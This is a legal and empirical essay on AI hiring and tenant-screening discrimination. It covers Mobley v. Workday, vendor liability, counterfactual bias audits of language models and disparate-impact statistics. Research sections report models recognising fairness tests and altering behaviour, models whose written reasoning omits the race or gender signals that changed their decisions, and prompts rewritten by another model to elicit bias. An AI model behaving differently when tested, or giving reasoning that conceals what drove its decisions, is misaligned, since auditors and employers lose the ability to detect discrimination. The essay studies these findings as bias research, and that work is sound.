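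In January 2026 Workday argued again that the act does not cover applicants, and gave two new reasons. It said that Congress had considered bills to cover applicants without passing them, and that *Rabin* had relied on deference to the EEOC, which *Loper Bright* ended. Judge Lin rejected both arguments on March 6, HR Dive (2026) reported. She wrote that the Supreme Court has turned down similar arguments based on failed bills, and that *Rabin* did not depend on deference. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's long-held position that the act covers applicants. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing found Workday's arguments so weak that she wondered why its lawyers had made them.

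She is right about *Loper Bright*, but the argument from the statute's text is much stronger. The full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits accepted it, and the Supreme Court, which reads statutes closely, might too. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately because an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Ninth Circuit may therefore not decide the question for years. If it agrees with the other two circuits, the federal age claim will fail for everyone who joined the case.

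### California law and the gaps in a résumé

The plaintiffs can also pursue claims under state law. On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, including age claims, to proceed. Workday had argued that the act could not apply to people outside California seeking jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs answered that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and the judge agreed that a state may regulate conduct within its own borders regardless of where the applicant lives.

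Workday also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a law firm's account by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the judge rejected this argument based on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*. In that 2023 case, job applicants sued the company that did their pre-employment medical screening. The California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in activities that the act regulates.

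This removes an obstacle that had stopped Mobley two years earlier, when he accused Workday of aiding and abetting its customers. That claim failed because he had not said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew, and under *Raines* he doesn't have to. California's civil rights regulator also wrote automated systems into its definition of "agent" in October 2025, so the agent theory no longer rests on one judge's view there.

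The June ruling also revived a disability claim. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, had alleged that Workday's tools screened her out, but Judge Lin dismissed the claim in March because the complaint gave no facts about how software could do that. Hughes then alleged that the tools pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or gaps that match a period of treatment. The judge let the claim continue, though she was deciding mainly whether Hughes had permission to add these allegations, not whether they were true. The theory suits language models well, since a model that reads a whole work history also reads the gaps, even if nobody tells it to look for them.

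### Where the case stands

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn the suit into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' evidence from a Workday witness that more than 356 million applications went through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million job offers.

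Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It says that for the great majority of the people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

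The company also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks because, at roughly one offer for every 13 applications, most applicants are rejected or hear nothing whether or not the employer uses AI. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age and race at both groups of employers. The lack of those rates is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, who must show at this second stage that the members' claims belong together. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

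### Tenant scores

Housing cases reach vendors more directly, because the Fair Housing Act bans certain conduct without limiting the ban to landlords. One provision makes it unlawful to "make unavailable or deny" a home because of race or another listed trait. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in federal court in Massachusetts, tested whether a company that only scores tenants can violate this provision.

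Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 when the building required 443, and the management company told her that it could not override the score. She and other applicants alleged that the score relied on credit history and did not account for vouchers paying much of the rent, and that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords decide whom to accept. In July 2023 the court refused to dismiss the federal claim, reasoning that a company whose score leads landlords to turn people away can help make housing unavailable even if it owns none.

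SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers unless a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the score. The settlement sets no precedent, and nobody knows whether the plaintiffs would have proved a disparate impact.

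SafeRent, under its earlier name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, had won a similar argument in Connecticut six days before the Massachusetts ruling. Its product in that case searched criminal records, and it flagged a disabled man whose mother wanted him to move in with her. After a trial, the judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not reach the vendor, because the landlord had chosen which records should count and made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed. The two rulings can be reconciled because the Connecticut landlord had set the rule, much like an employer with a spreadsheet, while in Massachusetts SafeRent had designed the score that Louis failed to reach.

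Vendors that sell to lenders are less likely to be liable. ECOA regulates creditors, and Regulation B defines creditors as people who regularly take part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A company that only sells a score may fall outside that definition, which would leave the applicant to sue the lender.

### Could the model provider be an agent?

Suppose a vendor builds its résumé screener on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 6. Under the *Mobley* ruling, the vendor could well be the employer's agent. The model provider is further removed, since no employer asked it to screen anyone and it may not know that the screener exists.

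A plaintiff would argue from the model's function, since Judge Lin asked what task the employer had handed over and the model carries out that task. The spreadsheet comparison also fails if the prompt merely asks for the best candidates, because a spreadsheet applies a rule that somebody typed in, while the model fills in what "best" means from its training, which the provider controlled. The common law also recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of its work. Finally, a correction by the provider would reach every vendor that uses the model.

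The arguments that a model provider is not the employer's agent are stronger under current law. Agency requires both parties to agree that one will act for the other, and a provider that sells access to a general-purpose model has agreed only to process text. Chang concludes that publishers of models whose weights anyone can download and run are not agents, since they have no contract with the employer. A provider that runs the model on its own servers does have a contract, but usually with the vendor and for a purpose other than hiring.

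Chang also draws on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT had given a journalist false statements about a radio host. The journalist had written the prompt and judged the answer, so on Chang's account he remained the decision-maker. Because it was a defamation case, it offers only an analogy. A practical objection to holding the provider liable is that a provider that has never seen the position cannot show that its model's scores are job-related.

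Providers can also point to their terms of use. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing and credit. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats résumé screening, rental eligibility and loan approval as high-risk uses that require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI is involved. Anthropic has said that these requirements apply to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses, so it is unclear whether they cover a screening tool whose scores only recruiters see.

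Such terms help a provider deny that it agreed to make hiring decisions, but both policies allow screening under conditions. A provider therefore could not easily claim that it never expected its model to assess job applicants. A court would probably look at what the provider actually did. A company that sells its own hiring product, or tunes a model for résumé scoring at a vendor's request, is acting as a vendor and should expect to be treated as one.

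### When each company blames the other

In principle, disparate impact law leaves employers and vendors little room to shift blame to each other. Intent is irrelevant, so an employer cannot escape liability by saying it didn't know how the tool worked. But evidence is hard to gather because the vendor knows how the model scores people, while the employer knows whom it hired. When the *Mobley* plaintiffs sought applicant data, some of Workday's customers told them to ask Workday, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not control the data.

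Title VII covers only employers with at least 15 employees. A vendor that screens applicants for a ten-person firm is not the agent of a covered employer, so federal law may apply to neither company, even if the vendor uses the same model for thousands of other clients.

Intentional discrimination becomes harder to prove as more companies are involved. In Judge Lin's hypothetical, the vendor knew that its tool excluded graduates of Black colleges. If a general-purpose model had picked up that tendency in training, the employer, the vendor and the model's provider might all be unaware of it. An applicant would then have to rely on disparate impact.

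The vendor and the employer can also agree on who pays. Chang notes that Workday negotiates indemnities with its customers, under which one side covers the other's legal losses. An indemnity shifts the cost of a judgment but does not change whom an applicant may sue. Colorado has legislated on how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Elsewhere, a small employer may have to accept whatever terms its vendor offers.

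## Do language models treat protected groups differently?

Language models sometimes treat protected groups differently, but the size and direction of the difference vary. Tests of models from 2023 and 2024 often found that Black applicants fared worse. When newer models receive applications that differ only in the name, most show small gaps or none, and the gaps usually favour Black and female applicants. This evidence comes from experiments with invented or altered applications, so it cannot show that Workday's software, or any other product in use, discriminated against anyone.

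### From fake résumés to counterfactual audits

Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively white or distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, and in 2022 they reported a gap of 1.6 points. Enforcers of the Fair Housing Act have long used a similar technique, comparing how agents treat buyers who have similar backgrounds but different protected traits (*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, 2026).

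In a counterfactual audit, a language model evaluates job applications as an employer would. The auditor makes copies of one application that differ only in a signal of a protected trait, usually the name. The auditor then gives the model each copy with the same prompt and records how often its answer changes and which group benefits.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level vacancies and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 of those pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, so white names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. A split that uneven would almost never arise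 by chance if names made no difference.

Auditors also need to check that the model detects the race and gender each application is meant to signal. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

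### The 2024 audits

In a prominent early test published in March 2024, Bloomberg reporters put names distinctive of different groups on equally qualified résumés and had GPT-3.5 rank them 1,000 times. Some gaps were large enough to fail the benchmarks used to assess job discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). The Business of Fashion reported that Black Americans' names were the least likely to rank first for a financial analyst job. The pattern differed for a human resources job, where the model ranked Hispanic women's names first nearly twice as often as any set of men's names, ZDNET reported. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, the recruiting executive Lerner disputed the racial finding on statistical grounds and concluded that ChatGPT was bad at recruiting but not racist.

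Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe an experiment they first published in 2024. Three models turned 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations into lists of numbers, and the researchers selected the 10% of résumés whose numbers were closest to those of each job. White names were favored in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Black men's names were never favored over white men's.

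Those percentages are the share of tests each group won, not how much better its chances were. The white names were also about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, a ratio chosen to mirror the US population. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how rare a name is rather than the race it suggests.

Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the other direction, with women scoring moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scoring moderately higher than white ones. They took the applications of 801 real candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, wrote eight versions of each with different combinations of race and gender, and had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral score them from 1 to 5. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted both when the model was told to follow the EEOC's guidelines and when the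 researchers replaced the school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was about as large as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points, and it was wider for applicants with weaker credit. All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

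Those prompts stated the applicant's race, which a lender would have no good reason to do. When Bowen and colleagues signalled race only through names, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. When they signalled race through cities with larger or smaller Black populations, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 1.6 points less often for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds.

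Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared how language models judged speakers of African American English and of standard American English, using dialect to signal race. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit that reviews this literature, the models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. This could affect tenants, because landlords and agents already use language models to screen tenants' messages. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found no guidelines that require anyone to test such systems for dialect bias before release.

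There seems to be no published audit of a language model that screens rental applications. The closest work is on housing searches. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 suggested different areas to people of different races.

### Newer models

In Gao and colleagues' study, nine of the 13 models released in 2024 or later favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models they tested for gender favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender.

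They suggest that providers' later rounds of training first overcorrected an old bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and its comparison includes only one earlier model. Release date also cannot explain everything, since some of the models that charged Black borrowers more in Bowen and colleagues' experiment came out in 2024.

Even results for the same model can conflict. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* presents a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. If an employer advanced everyone whom GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at least 80 out of 100, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, while Black men's would fall by 1.4. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. An's results also show why auditors should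 examine race and gender together, since the effects for Black women and Black men would nearly cancel out in an average for all Black applicants.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, consumer credit and emergency medicine to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applicants one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

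A test can also find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers planted artificial gaps in some rankings. Their method reliably detected the larger gaps but not ones as small as those in dispute. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charity applications. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending, so a small effect there remains possible. They also used only 12 base profiles in each field and signalled race and gender only by name.

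### When the prompt looks like real hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts short, but an employer's prompt may also describe the company and how selective it wants to be. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of such details in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They first used simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no gap. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

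With the same anti-discrimination instructions in place, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In one open model from Mistral, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Details from Meta's careers page produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

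Making the models reason step by step before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who reviewed it for signs of discrimination would have found none.

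Removing names from résumés did not prevent racial bias either. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group membership to anonymised résumés, either for a historically Black college, such as Howard, or for a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. The plaintiff in *Mobley* alleges that his Morehouse degree counted against him, so the audit supports his claim that software can infer race from a college but not his claim about the direction of the bias.

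### Correcting the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how the models process race and gender. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran examples about Black and white people through the model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that tracks race. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If the Black examples averaged 4 along it and the white ones 2, every résumé would be set to 3, whatever the applicant's name. They did the same for gender.

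Correcting the models' activations cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1 point, including gaps caused by college names. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The correction was applied only to models whose weights anyone can download. An employer that uses a model through a provider's servers usually cannot alter its activations, so the provider would have to make the correction.

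The correction stops the model from using race and does not aim for a particular racial balance. That should make it easier to defend under *Ricci* than changing a prompt until the results look right, though no court appears to have considered it.

The preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) argues that a model can pass an audit and still carry a hidden risk of bias. The researchers built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and their main model, Google's Gemma 3, treated the pairs equally. Its activations still differed by race, and when the researchers added that difference back in, nearly all of the affected decisions reversed in some settings. They added it at 5 to 40 times its normal size, which no ordinary application would do. They also used a second language model to rewrite the prompt until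 Gemma disadvantaged Black applicants, without ever asking it to discriminate. This is a more practical concern, because a model that passes an audit with one prompt may fail with another.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in the wording of both the prompt and the job advertisement explain part of the conflict. In tests on open models, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in an advertisement favored non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit disadvantaged them. An employer could therefore change the direction of the bias by editing the advertisement.

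Instructions not to discriminate have also had mixed results. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%. Telling it to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions failed once the prompt contained realistic details. Employers cannot assume that such an instruction works without testing it in their own prompts.

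A model may also treat groups differently when it rates people individually than when it ranks them side by side. In a ranking, the order in which applicants are listed can matter as much as race. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first applicant listed gained about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest demographic effect they measured, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. Auditors who always list the same group first could mistake this advantage for discrimination.

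Names are also an imperfect signal of race because they suggest social class too. Models may respond differently when the signal is dialect, college or an explicit label. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open models on invented résumés for Australian professional jobs, and found that the models could identify applicants' backgrounds from the résumés' prose after the names were removed.

Some models may look fair because they judge applicants poorly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that scores everyone about the same will pass a test that changes only the applicant's name, but an employer would have trouble showing that its scores relate to the job.

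Finally, models can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that were identical except for the names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. The models ranked all four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. To get a meaningful ranking, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

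### People who follow the model's advice

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, but that protects applicants only if the person corrects the model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled. HR Dive reported that participants who worked without AI, or with a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, in either direction, participants matched its bias. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

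The researchers set the bias themselves, so the experiment does not show how biased real hiring tools are, but it does suggest that recruiters would not reliably notice a bias of that size. The same research group argues in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

Green and Chen (2019) found something similar in an older experiment, in which people made pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

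If recruiters behave this way, a vendor will find it harder to argue that its recommendations did not affect who was hired. Employers could check by recording how often recruiters depart from the tool's advice for each group.

### What an audit shows in law

An audit shows whether a model's answer changes when a particular signal, such as an applicant's name, changes. A disparate impact claim requires a separate test of how a practice affected actual applicants, who differ in much more than their names.

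A model can therefore pass an audit and still produce a disparity. Suppose it takes two points off every résumé with a two-year career gap. It would give Emily and Lakisha the same score for the same résumé, so a name test would not reveal the problem. But if women in the applicant pool have more career gaps than men, the model will reject women at a higher rate. Scoring applicants on education or postcode can have similar effects on other groups.

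Gaebler and colleagues found limits to name tests in their own data. When they removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed, and they could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. The results also depended on the passing score. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants with a cutoff of 5, but less often with a cutoff of 4. The sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely, and the researchers could not tell whether they came from bias or from differences in qualifications.

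A model can also fail an audit when the disparity is too small to trigger the four-fifths rule. If it shortlisted 56% of white applicants and 54% of otherwise identical Black applicants, the ratio would be 96%, far above the rule's 80% threshold. The gap could still deny many people an interview if employers used the model for millions of applications. It would also be evidence that the model responded to race, although whether that counts as intentional discrimination when no person intended it is a separate question.

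An audit is most useful in court if it reproduces the defendant's system. A plaintiff who tests ChatGPT with their own prompt learns little about a vendor's product, which may use different instructions, another version of the model and its own cutoff. For the same reason, an audit that finds no bias in the underlying model is weak evidence for a vendor's defence. Evidence about outcomes has to come from the deployer's own records. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), for example, examined a financial technology company's actual loan data.

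## Can a rejected applicant prove that the model caused the disparity?

A rejected applicant can in principle prove that the model caused the disparity, but only with records that the employer or its vendor holds. Besides any audit of the model, she needs figures on how real applicants fared and evidence that an identifiable part of the hiring process produced the disparity. According to Workday, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* still have no data on applicants' ages after nearly four years of litigation.

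### What the applicant has to show

In 1991 Congress wrote the first step of a Title VII disparate-impact case into section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the U.S. Code. The applicant must show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" on a protected group. She must name a practice, show a disparity and connect the two. If she challenges several practices, she must make the connection for each.

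The one exception is that the court may treat the employer's whole decision process as a single practice if she can show that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

The employer does not have to justify using the model until the applicant proves that the model caused the disparity. It can also avoid justifying a practice by showing that the practice did not cause the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to demand more proof of causation, but judges do not have to follow its opinion.

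### How large a gap counts

Suppose 1,000 people apply for warehouse jobs, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. A language model scores their résumés, and the employer interviews everyone above a cutoff. In group A 180 people pass, or 30%. In group B 84 pass, or 21%. Group B's pass rate is 0.70 times group A's, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

The four-fifths rule takes no account of luck, so courts also look at statistical significance. Overall, 264 of the 1,000 applicants passed, or 26.4%. If group membership made no difference, about 106 people in group B should have passed, which is 22 more than did. To find out whether luck could explain the shortfall, a statistician divides the gap in pass rates by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance alone:

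z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.264 × 0.736 × (1/600 + 1/400)] = 0.09 / 0.0285 ≈ 3.2

If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this wide in either direction would occur less than 0.2% of the time. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court regarded differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect, and courts have since applied that threshold in hiring cases.

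The two tests can disagree. An employer that interviews 5 of 10 people from one group and 2 of 10 from the other has a ratio of 0.40, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. A vendor that passes 30% of 100,000 people in one group and 29.5% of 100,000 in the other has a ratio of 0.98 and a z of about 2.4. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small, and a small gap can count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

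The result also depends on the cutoff, as it did in the Texas teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied. An applicant who sees only the scores, and not the employer's cutoff, cannot calculate a selection rate.

### Combined figures can mislead

Many employers handle too few applications to produce a statistically significant result, so plaintiffs have good reason to pool data from employers that use the same vendor. But careless pooling can create a disparity that exists at none of the individual employers, as these invented figures show.

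| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Combined | 220 of 600 (36.7%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.55 |

Each employer treats the groups identically. The combined ratio is 0.55 because most people in group B applied to Employer Y, which rejects nearly everyone. The combined z is about 5.6, so the disparity is highly statistically significant even though neither employer caused it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

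Combining results from different employers can also hide a disparity. Suppose one employer passes 60 of 100 people in group A and 120 of 300 in group B, while another passes 75 of 300 in group A and 15 of 100 in group B. Both favour group A, by 60% to 40% and by 25% to 15%, but the combined results show no disparity because each group has 135 passes out of 400.

The usual solution is to compare applicants within each employer, or preferably within each job, and then add up the results. If group made no difference, we would expect group B to have 50 passes at Employer X and 30 at Employer Y, for a total of 80, which is the number it had.

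Workday raised this difficulty in its November 2026 filings, but without the arithmetic. According to Bot Mutiny, the company objects that the proposed classes cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers over six years, and says the court could only judge agency job by job. That is a good reason to calculate the statistics separately for each job, but the results can still be combined. When Judge Lin allowed the age collective in May 2025, she thought its members shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. That ruling was preliminary, though, and the plaintiffs now need the statistics on disparate impact.

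### Which practice is it?

A language model is usually one of several steps in a decision. Suppose the warehouse employer also requires a forklift licence, and its software removes everyone without one before the model scores the rest. That rule eliminates 100 people from group A and 120 from group B. The model then passes 180 of the remaining 500 in group A (36%) and 84 of the remaining 280 in group B (30%).

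The same 264 people get interviews as before, but the model's own ratio is now 0.83 and its z is 1.7. The licence rule's ratio is 0.84, so neither step falls below four-fifths, although the ratio for the whole process is still 0.70. An applicant who blamed the model alone would probably lose. If she challenged the licence rule instead, she would have strong statistics (a z of about 5), but the employer could probably justify requiring forklift drivers to have a licence.

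Examining each step can also help applicants. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot defend a discriminatory test by showing that its final promotions were balanced. A model that screens out too many women is therefore open to challenge even if recruiters later offset this by selecting more of the remaining women.

The model step combines a model, a prompt and a cutoff. If one employer's prompt asks for "the strongest career trajectory" and another's asks only whether the applicant has listed certain skills, the same model could reject women at very different rates for the two employers. An applicant suing the employer should usually challenge the combination, because that is what the employer used to reject people. Plaintiffs suing a vendor need to point to something its customers share, but the customers' prompts or settings may differ.

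Workday is already making this argument about its own tools. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. In the New Zealand legal commentary *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) notes that the court has put off deciding whether any disparity comes from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms.

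Those two explanations may be hard to separate. According to the May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that another tool, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If that is true, the software reproduces the employer's bias, and each employer in effect has a different tool. BIN 1230 reports that Workday disputes the broader claim that it trains its AI on employers' existing workforces.

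Human review also makes causation harder to prove. Workday says recruiters and hiring managers make every decision to reject. A court could test that claim with records showing whether anyone opened an application before rejecting it and how often recruiters advanced people with low ratings. Suppose they advanced 40% of those rated "strong" and 1% of those rated "low". The ratings could have caused that gap, or the recruiters could have independently reached the same judgments. If they never opened the low-rated applications, only the first explanation is left.

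Some employers have a person check only the borderline scores and let the model decide the rest. An analyst should measure the disparity in each group separately, because combined figures could hide how the model treated the applicants no person reviewed.

### New versions and unstable scores

The applicant also needs a period in which the practice stayed the same. Suppose the 1,000 warehouse applications arrived over a year in which the vendor replaced the model three times, and each of the four versions scored 150 people from group A and 100 from group B. With pass rates still at 30% and 21%, the z-score for each version is only about 1.6.

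Adding up the comparisons within each version brings the figure back to 3.2. The employer will reply that the four versions were separate practices, none with a significant effect. Title VII does not define "practice", and a court could reasonably accept either view. The applicant's case would be stronger if the prompt, the cutoff and the purpose had stayed the same, and weaker if most of the gap came from one version that the vendor has since dropped.

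Once a provider retires a model, an outside expert may also be unable to rerun old applications through it. A newer version might score the same résumés differently, so testing it would not prove how the old one scored them. The plaintiff then depends on whatever scores the employer or vendor saved at the time.

A disparate impact case compares pass rates across many people, so variation from one run to the next does not create a gap between groups if it affects them equally. But the variation does make it harder to prove that bias caused a particular applicant's rejection. An applicant who scored 6 when the cutoff was 7 might have passed on a second run, and nobody can tell whether bias or randomness kept her from getting an interview.

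She also has to show that the model scored her, which Workday disputes for most members of the age collective. Candidate Skills Match can return "pending" or "unable to score" instead of a rating, so applying to an employer that had switched it on does not prove that she was scored.

### Does the exception for inseparable processes help?

An applicant can challenge a language model's score without using the exception, because a single test is already a particular practice. Plaintiffs have never had to show which questions on a written exam caused a disparity before challenging the exam. The applicant therefore does not need to show how much the score depends on the college, the career gap or the phrasing of a résumé, though the exception seems to fit language models because nobody can separate those influences.

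The exception matters more for the parts around the model. Congress told courts to consult only one document as legislative history for this provision, a memorandum that senators placed in the Congressional Record in October 1991. Its example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. Both requirements were meant to measure strength, so a court may analyse them together as "functionally-integrated practices". A model, its prompt and its cutoff fit that description well, since together they form one method of scoring.

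A longer process is less likely to qualify. A licence check, a model's score and a recruiter's decision happen one after another, and an employer with good records can measure the effect of each. The question is harder when the employer kept no record of the steps. The applicant can argue that the steps are not capable of separation "for analysis" when the evidence needed to analyse them does not exist. The employer will answer that they were always separable. The applicant has the better argument, because otherwise an employer could defeat the claim by failing to keep records, but the wording does not settle the question.

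Even an applicant who qualifies for the exception must prove that the combined process caused the disparity. The exception also helps less against a vendor, which will argue that it should not be liable for steps its customers control. It does not apply to age claims, because Congress added it only to Title VII, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* that the older and stricter *Wards Cove* approach still governs the ADEA. The age collective in *Mobley*, the only nationwide group the court has approved, must therefore identify the specific tool responsible.

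### Robust causality in housing cases

Tenants must prove the same three elements under the Fair Housing Act, but for that statute the Supreme Court set out the test itself. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the majority set a "robust causality requirement". Orrick's *Supreme Court Upholds Disparate Impact Under Fair Housing Act* (2015) explains that this requirement is meant to protect defendants from liability for racial disparities they did not create. Racial imbalance alone does not establish a case.

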